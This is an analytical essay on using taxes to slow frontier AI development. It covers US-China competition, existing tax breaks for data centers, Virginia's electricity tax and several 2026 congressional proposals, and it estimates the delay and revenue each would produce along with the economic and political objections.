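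Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that authoritarian governments make catastrophic AI accidents more likely because they suppress dissent and bad news, as the Soviet Union did before the Chernobyl disaster. If so, a tax meant to improve safety could move the most dangerous stage of AI development to the people least likely to manage it safely. The argument rests on past disasters, though, not on the conduct of Chinese AI developers. The Carnegie Endowment notes that China already requires companies to register and test their models under the most extensive AI regulations in the world.

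One reply is that slower progress in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese developers learn from American models and methods. For example, they can train their own models on the outputs of American ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American developers stopped completely, China would need about a year to catch up. At its current speed it would need only four to eight months, so the estimate implies that China would advance at one-third to two-thirds of its current speed without new American work to copy.

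Suppose America leads China by six months, half of China's progress depends on American progress, and a tax makes American developers take a year to do six months' work. If China were unaffected, it would make a year's progress in that time and close the gap. But if the half that depends on American work slowed to the American pace, China would make nine months' progress and remain three months behind. Copying would therefore reduce the loss of the American lead but not prevent it.

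The evidence for this reply is thin. The one-year figure is the AI Futures Project's own judgment. *America First*, an essay that raises the possibility that slowing the United States alone would slow the world, relies on public statements, social media posts and one researcher's rough estimate of where the Chinese model Kimi K3 got its abilities. It calls its own argument speculation and notes that Chinese developers invented several techniques that American companies now use. Nobody seems to have measured how much of each new Chinese model's ability comes from American models, which would be a better test.

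Another reply is that the United States has enough of a lead to give some of it up, and can speed up again if China gets too close. Even if a tax halved the compute in the United States, the country would still have more than two and a half times as much as China. But hardware gives little protection, since an advantage of more than five to one in compute has produced a lead of only a few months. The AI Futures Project accepts that a slowdown in the United States alone can gain at most about a year, while an international agreement could gain much more.

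Speeding up again would also take time, perhaps two years if a tax on all chips had led companies to build fewer data centers. The government would have to notice early that China was catching up, and Chinese companies might not reveal their best models.

The AI Futures Project adds that a lead is worth little if China can steal the models behind it. American companies can't yet protect their models against a determined foreign government, so racing ahead could give both countries the same system at almost the same time. Slower progress combined with better security might leave the United States further ahead when it mattered most. But a tax doesn't make companies improve their security, so getting this benefit would take a separate security requirement or a credit against the tax for companies that improve it.

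China might also choose to slow down, since its leaders have their own reasons to want safe AI. Its regulations show that it can control its developers, but not that it would accept slower progress, since according to the Carnegie Endowment they haven't dramatically slowed innovation. The AI Futures Project would tighten its proposed limit on risk if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China accelerated. A government could adjust a tax rate in the same way if it could measure the gap between the two countries well enough to know when to act.

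## The AI taxes proposed and enacted so far

American tax law makes compute cheaper, mainly by letting companies deduct the cost of equipment early and by exempting data centers from state sales taxes. In 2026, legislators proposed ending some of these tax breaks and adding new taxes. Most of these legislators wanted to raise money for displaced workers or for communities near data centers. None of the measures whose size can be estimated would delay frontier AI by much more than two weeks.

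### How current tax law favors AI investment

A company that buys equipment normally deducts the cost from its taxable profits over several years. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 permanently allows companies to deduct the full cost in the first year, which is called 100 percent bonus depreciation. According to the Compute Law Blog, this covers a data center's servers, AI chips, networking gear and cooling equipment. The same law lets companies deduct the cost of research in the United States immediately instead of over five years.

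The equipment write-off changes only the timing of deductions, so it is worth much less than its name suggests. Suppose a cloud company buys $100 of chips and pays the federal rate of 21 percent on its profits. With the write-off, it saves $21 in tax at once. Without it, the company would deduct $20 in the first year, $32 in the second and the rest over the following four. If it discounts future savings at 10 percent a year, the tax saved by those deductions is worth $17.86 today. The chips cost $79 after tax with the write-off and $82.14 without it, so losing the write-off would mean the company needed about 4 percent more rent to break even.

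Chips and servers make up roughly 70 percent of the yearly cost of compute, if $30 billion of hardware per gigawatt lasts five years and the total cost is $8.5 billion a year. Ending the write-off would then raise the price of compute by about 3 percent, or by 1.5 percent with a discount rate of 5 percent.

By the same calculation, the immediate deduction for research lowers the cost of rented research compute by about 5 percent for a profitable company. It is the closest tax rule to a subsidy for R&D compute, though it also covers all other research. Neither of the two main Senate data center proposals mentions it.

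Frontier developers that make losses get less from these deductions, because they have no profits to deduct them from. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax for this reason. They benefit from the equipment write-off only if cloud companies pass it on through lower rents. The cloud companies use a range of tax breaks, and Ramzanali cites effective federal tax rates of 1.4 percent for Amazon, 2.4 percent for Microsoft, 3.6 percent for Meta and 7.9 percent for Alphabet.

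State sales tax exemptions may matter more than the federal write-off. Virginia's was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). The Texas Tribune reports that Texas's exemption will cost at least $3.1 billion over two years and that legislators are considering whether to limit or end it. Taxing the hardware at Georgia's combined sales tax rate of about 7.5 percent would raise the price of compute by about 5 percent, more than ending the federal write-off would.

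### Virginia's tax on data center electricity

Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, enacted the first American tax on the electricity they use. Operators pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 through June 2028 under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026). Governor Abigail Spanberger signed the budget containing the tax on June 30, according to Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026). She said she wanted the industry to pay "its fair share" without raising costs for families, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026).

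For an AI chip that uses 1.5 kilowatts of power and rents for $2 an hour, the tax comes to 1.65 cents an hour, or 0.8 percent of the rent. It also covers electricity that operators generate themselves, so they can't avoid it by installing their own gas turbines.

The state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds the rest to operators in proportion to what they paid. Collections reach that cap once data centers use about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If they used 80 billion, operators would pay $880 million and get $280 million back, and the effective rate would fall to 0.75 cents per kilowatt-hour. Above the cap, the tax per unit of computing therefore falls as the industry grows, while a government trying to slow AI would want it to rise.

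Legislators also kept the sales tax exemption (Wingfield, 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). At its 2025 value, the exemption is worth about three times the new tax's maximum revenue, so Virginia still subsidizes data centers overall. *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (TaxProf Blog, 2026) describes this combination as a possible model for other states because it attracts investment first and then charges for the costs of operation. The model suits states that want data centers without higher electricity bills.

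### Proposals in Congress

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* on July 21. It would end the equipment write-off for AI data centers, which it defines as those that have at least one graphics chip and devote at least 20 percent of their use to AI. Those with a Gold or Platinum rating under the LEED environmental standard would keep the write-off. For a gigawatt of capacity with $30 billion of hardware, the write-off is worth about $940 million, so most owners would probably build to the LEED standard unless doing so cost almost that much more. The bill would then make data centers greener without raising the price of compute much.

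Lautz and colleagues estimate that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. Most of that would come in the early years, including $6.9 billion in 2027. By 2034 the bill would reduce revenue, because companies would be taking the deductions it had postponed. The bill could be harder on companies short of cash in the early years. In the example above, buying the chips would reduce a profitable company's cash by $95.80 in the first year instead of $79, which is 21 percent more, and the company would recover most of the difference later.

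The proposal closest to a national compute tax comes from Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), which the committee's Democratic staff released in August, would end the write-off for new data centers and tax data center operators' revenue at a "low single-digit rate". The money would go first to people whom AI harms economically. The staff say the plan would not end data center development or make the United States lose its lead in AI. On October 23 Wyden released draft legislation, which would also end research tax credits for data centers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026).

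A tax on data center revenue would miss companies that use their own data centers, because they receive no rent. Wyden's staff would close this gap by setting a minimum revenue equal to the data center's costs plus a normal profit. Suppose a gigawatt data center costs $8.5 billion a year and officials add 15 percent for profit. The minimum revenue would be almost $9.8 billion, and a 3 percent tax on it would be $293 million, whether the owner rents out the chips or trains its own models on them. The minimum would apply to companies with more than $25 billion of data center assets, and to any data center that sells more than half its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on them. Google meets the asset threshold, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend enough to meet the customer threshold. A government could use the same method to tax compute more heavily, although the method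 doesn't distinguish research from other uses.

Two other proposals would tax energy. In May, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for an excise on data centers' energy use as part of a larger plan to pay for health care, jobs and education, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). She named no rate but wants the largest operators to pay the most (Particle's *Warren Proposes Energy Tax on Data Centers to Fund Worker Protections* describes the excise as "reasonable"). Representative Andrea Salinas has introduced a bill for a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that it would raise $1.76 billion a year for purposes such as housing and public lands.

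Representative Greg Casar's bill, also from August, would tax tokens at a rate linked to unemployment and spend the money on creating jobs. It is an example of a tax that rises automatically when a warning sign appears. But unemployment is a poor measure of catastrophic risk, and the tax, like other token taxes, would not apply to research.

Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June, would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in stock, and put the stock in a public fund. Existing shareholders would own a smaller share of each company, but the tax would not reduce the company's cash or raise the price it pays for chips.

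The tax could slow development if investors expected Congress to repeat it. If they thought a second tax would take 10 percent of their shares, they would pay only $90 for stock otherwise worth $100. A company that sold shares to buy compute would then have to sell about 11 percent more stock to buy the same number of chips. Fear of another stock tax would slow that company more than any of the data center taxes above.

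Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, advocates a compute tax. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer for the future* places him among those who would use such a tax to fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. His proposal has no settled rate, and no bill in Congress would enact it.

### The delay from each measure

The table shows the estimated delay from each measure, using the earlier formula with a price elasticity of 1 and compute that would otherwise grow fourfold a year. The estimates assume that developers bear the whole cost and that algorithms depend on compute. The estimate for Wyden's tax uses a rate of 3 percent.

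| Measure | What it taxes or ends | Status | Rise in price of research compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's electricity tax | 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour | In force | 0.8% | 2 days, for computing in Virginia |
| Salinas | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Bill | 0.8% | 2 days |
| Warner | Equipment write-off | Bill | 3%, or none with a LEED certificate | 1 week or none |
| Wyden | Data center revenue and the write-off | Draft bill | 6% | 2 weeks |
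| Warren | Data center energy, no rate given | Proposal | 0.75% for each cent per kilowatt-hour | 2 days for each cent |
| Yang | Compute, no rate given | Proposal | Depends on the rate | 2.6 days for each 1% |
| Casar | Tokens | Bill | None directly | None directly |
| Sanders | Company stock, once | Bill | **Unchanged** | None, unless investors expect a repeat |

Wyden's tax would cause a delay of about 10 days at a rate of 1 percent and three weeks at 5 percent. If Congress passed both Wyden's and Salinas's taxes and every state ended a sales tax exemption as large as Georgia's, the price of compute would rise by about 12 percent and the delay would be a month.

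These are probably overestimates, because data center owners can absorb some of the cost while chips are scarce, and algorithms may keep improving regardless of compute.

### Whether a tax can both slow AI and raise money

In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel of the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, argue that AI taxes have two conflicting aims, slowing AI and raising money. They say a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, so one that raises a lot of money can't do much to slow AI. They would rather tax income from capital in general, where they expect much of the gain from AI to go.

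Whether the two aims conflict depends on the price elasticity. If developers would spend $100 billion on compute without a tax, then a tax at rate t with elasticity e raises

revenue = $100 billion × t / (1 + t)^e

The table gives the yearly revenue and the delay, again with fourfold growth.

| Tax rate | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4.9 billion, 6 days | $4.8 billion, 13 days | $4.5 billion, 26 days |
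| 100% | $71 billion, 3 months | $50 billion, 6 months | $25 billion, 12 months |
| 300% | $150 billion, 6 months | $75 billion, 12 months | $19 billion, 24 months |
| 900% | $285 billion, 10 months | $90 billion, 20 months | $9 billion, 40 months |

With an elasticity of 1 or less, a higher rate slows AI more and also raises more money. The conflict that Gordon and Patel describe appears only when the elasticity, e, is above 1 and the rate exceeds 1/(e − 1), the point where revenue peaks. For an elasticity of 2, that peak is at a rate of 100 percent. At any given rate, the tax raises less if developers respond more strongly, but a legislature can choose only the rate.

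If companies can easily move, the computing left in the taxing country might have an elasticity of 5, like data center construction in Georgia. Revenue would then peak at a tax rate of 25 percent, and the lost computing would mostly continue elsewhere. The tax could therefore raise little money and barely delay AI development.

Revenue is limited even in the favorable cases. With an elasticity of 1, companies spend the same total with or without the tax, so the revenue can't exceed what they would have spent on compute. The largest cloud companies are spending roughly $700 billion on data centers this year, according to Wyden's staff. Taking all of it would provide less than $2,100 for each of 340 million Americans, compared with the $12,000 a year that Yang proposed for every adult in the 2020 campaign. The tax base is growing quickly, but these figures support the economist Anton Korinek's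 view, quoted in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Albrecht 2026), that a compute tax would raise only "a little bit of money".

### The economic case against taxing compute

Economist Brian Albrecht bases much of his case against a compute tax on Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees's result that governments should tax what people consume rather than the inputs businesses use to produce it. Suppose a bank can process its claims with $90 of AI or $92 of staff time. A 5 percent tax raises the cost of the AI to $94.50, so the bank uses staff, and society spends $2 more than necessary. A tax on the finished service would raise money without affecting the bank's choice.

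Korinek and Lee Lockwood apply this reasoning to AI in a January 2026 Brookings paper. They distinguish taxes on the stock of AI equipment, such as chips and data centers, from taxes on the flow of services it produces. They warn that taxing the equipment now would be like "taxing steel during the industrial revolution", and are more sympathetic to taxing AI services when consumers buy them. According to the Reason Foundation, they think taxing compute directly could make sense later, if AI systems did most of their work without people and wages no longer supplied most of the tax base.

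Their analysis is about how to raise money at the least cost to the economy, not how to slow research. Albrecht accepts that a compute tax would slow automation and might make sense for someone who simply wants less AI. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, wants to slow automation and has called a compute tax a "sensible policy lever" for doing so.

The Diamond–Mirrlees result also assumes that the input harms nobody outside the transaction. If training a model puts other people at risk, a tax on training can correct a distortion instead of creating one. Albrecht replies that compute may have external benefits too. Chipmakers learn to make chips more cheaply as they produce more of them, and AI may lead to inventions whose value the developer doesn't capture. The right tax could then be negative, meaning a subsidy. Albrecht doesn't try to estimate the harms or the benefits, and is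 skeptical of arguments from externalities in general because anyone can assert that AI is wonderful or deadly.

ITIF and the Reason Foundation emphasize productivity. Government forecasters expect US labor productivity to grow by 1.4 percent a year over the coming decade, while ITIF hopes AI can help restore the growth of more than 3 percent that was common in the 1960s. If AI would raise growth from 1.4 to 3 percent, delaying that by two weeks would leave output about 0.07 percent lower, or roughly $20 billion a year in an economy of $30 trillion. Delaying it by a year would cost almost $500 billion a year.

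This objection therefore has little force against the actual bills, because a tax too small to slow AI would also do little harm to productivity. Lautz and colleagues, who oppose Warner's bill, estimate that it would shrink the economy by less than 0.05 percent in the long run. The objection is much stronger against a tax that delays AI by a year. If the loss from that delay lasted ten years, it would total about $5 trillion. With each life valued at $10 million, the delay would be worth its cost if it made a disaster that killed every American about 0.15 percentage points less likely. Many supporters of a slowdown would expect a larger reduction in risk.

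### Could Wyden's tax take all the profit?

A different objection, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is that a tax on revenue could take all the profit that existing taxes leave a data center. Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*, considers a $1 billion data center with $220 million of revenue and a profit margin of 15 percent, or $33 million before tax. A 3 percent tax on revenue costs it $6.6 million, which is 20 percent of its profit. In Santa Clara County, California, existing taxes take 80 percent of the profit, mostly through property and electricity taxes, so the new tax would take the rest. In Charlotte, North Carolina, the total would rise from 24 to 44 percent.

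A revenue tax takes a share of profit equal to its rate divided by the profit margin. At a 10 percent margin, a 3 percent tax takes 30 percent of profits, and at a 2 percent margin it takes more than the whole profit. Wyden wants the tax to fall mainly on the giant cloud companies, but at the same rate it would take a larger share of profits from smaller competitors with thin margins.

Michel's arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the operator can't pass any of the tax on to customers. An operator that could raise its prices by 3.1 percent without losing customers would keep the same profit. Even without a price increase, the tax would take only 4.5 percent of the profit from a data center with a margin of about two-thirds, the margin initially implied by Phillips-Robins and colleagues' revenue estimate. Over time, operators with thin margins would build less, and rents would rise until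 new data centers were worth building again. That would slow the growth of compute somewhat, but it hardly supports Michel's warning that the tax could end data center construction.

Michel would rather tax profits because a profit tax interferes less with investment decisions. But a government that wants to slow AI would use a tax to interfere with those decisions.

Critics and supporters agree on ending some subsidies. Scott Lincicome, also of the Cato Institute, would start with the special tax breaks for data centers, and Leddy quotes his prediction that companies will build the centers anyway. Ending all the state exemptions would raise the price of compute almost as much as Wyden's whole plan would.

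### What could pass

A tax has a political advantage over a fixed limit because Congress can pass it by simple majority through budget reconciliation. Republicans passed the 2025 tax law this way after the vice president broke a tie in the Senate. Most other bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. In September 2026, Senate Democrats used that rule to block a House-passed bill on data centers' energy costs that they considered too weak (CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* (2026)).

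Reconciliation is only for measures that change government revenue or spending. Senators can object to any provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and the provision then needs 60 votes to stay in the bill. A compute tax would probably qualify, but a cap on compute or a safety-spending mandate probably wouldn't. Warner's bill might lose its disclosure rules but keep its tax increase. The reporting rules needed for a tax on research compute could face the same objection, unless supporters showed that the government couldn't collect the tax without them.

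The president can still veto an AI tax that Congress passes. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026 on the grounds that America must stay ahead of China. Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, opposes AI taxes for the same reason, though fellow Republican Josh Hawley called the idea "not bad". The public may be more receptive. Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64 percent of voters in closely contested states supported new taxes on AI and large technology companies, though those voters may not want AI development to slow.

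Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto, so a federal tax meant to slow AI is unlikely before Trump's term ends in January 2029 unless he changes his position. If frontier developers' compute keeps growing fourfold a year, they will have about 19 times as much by then as they have now.
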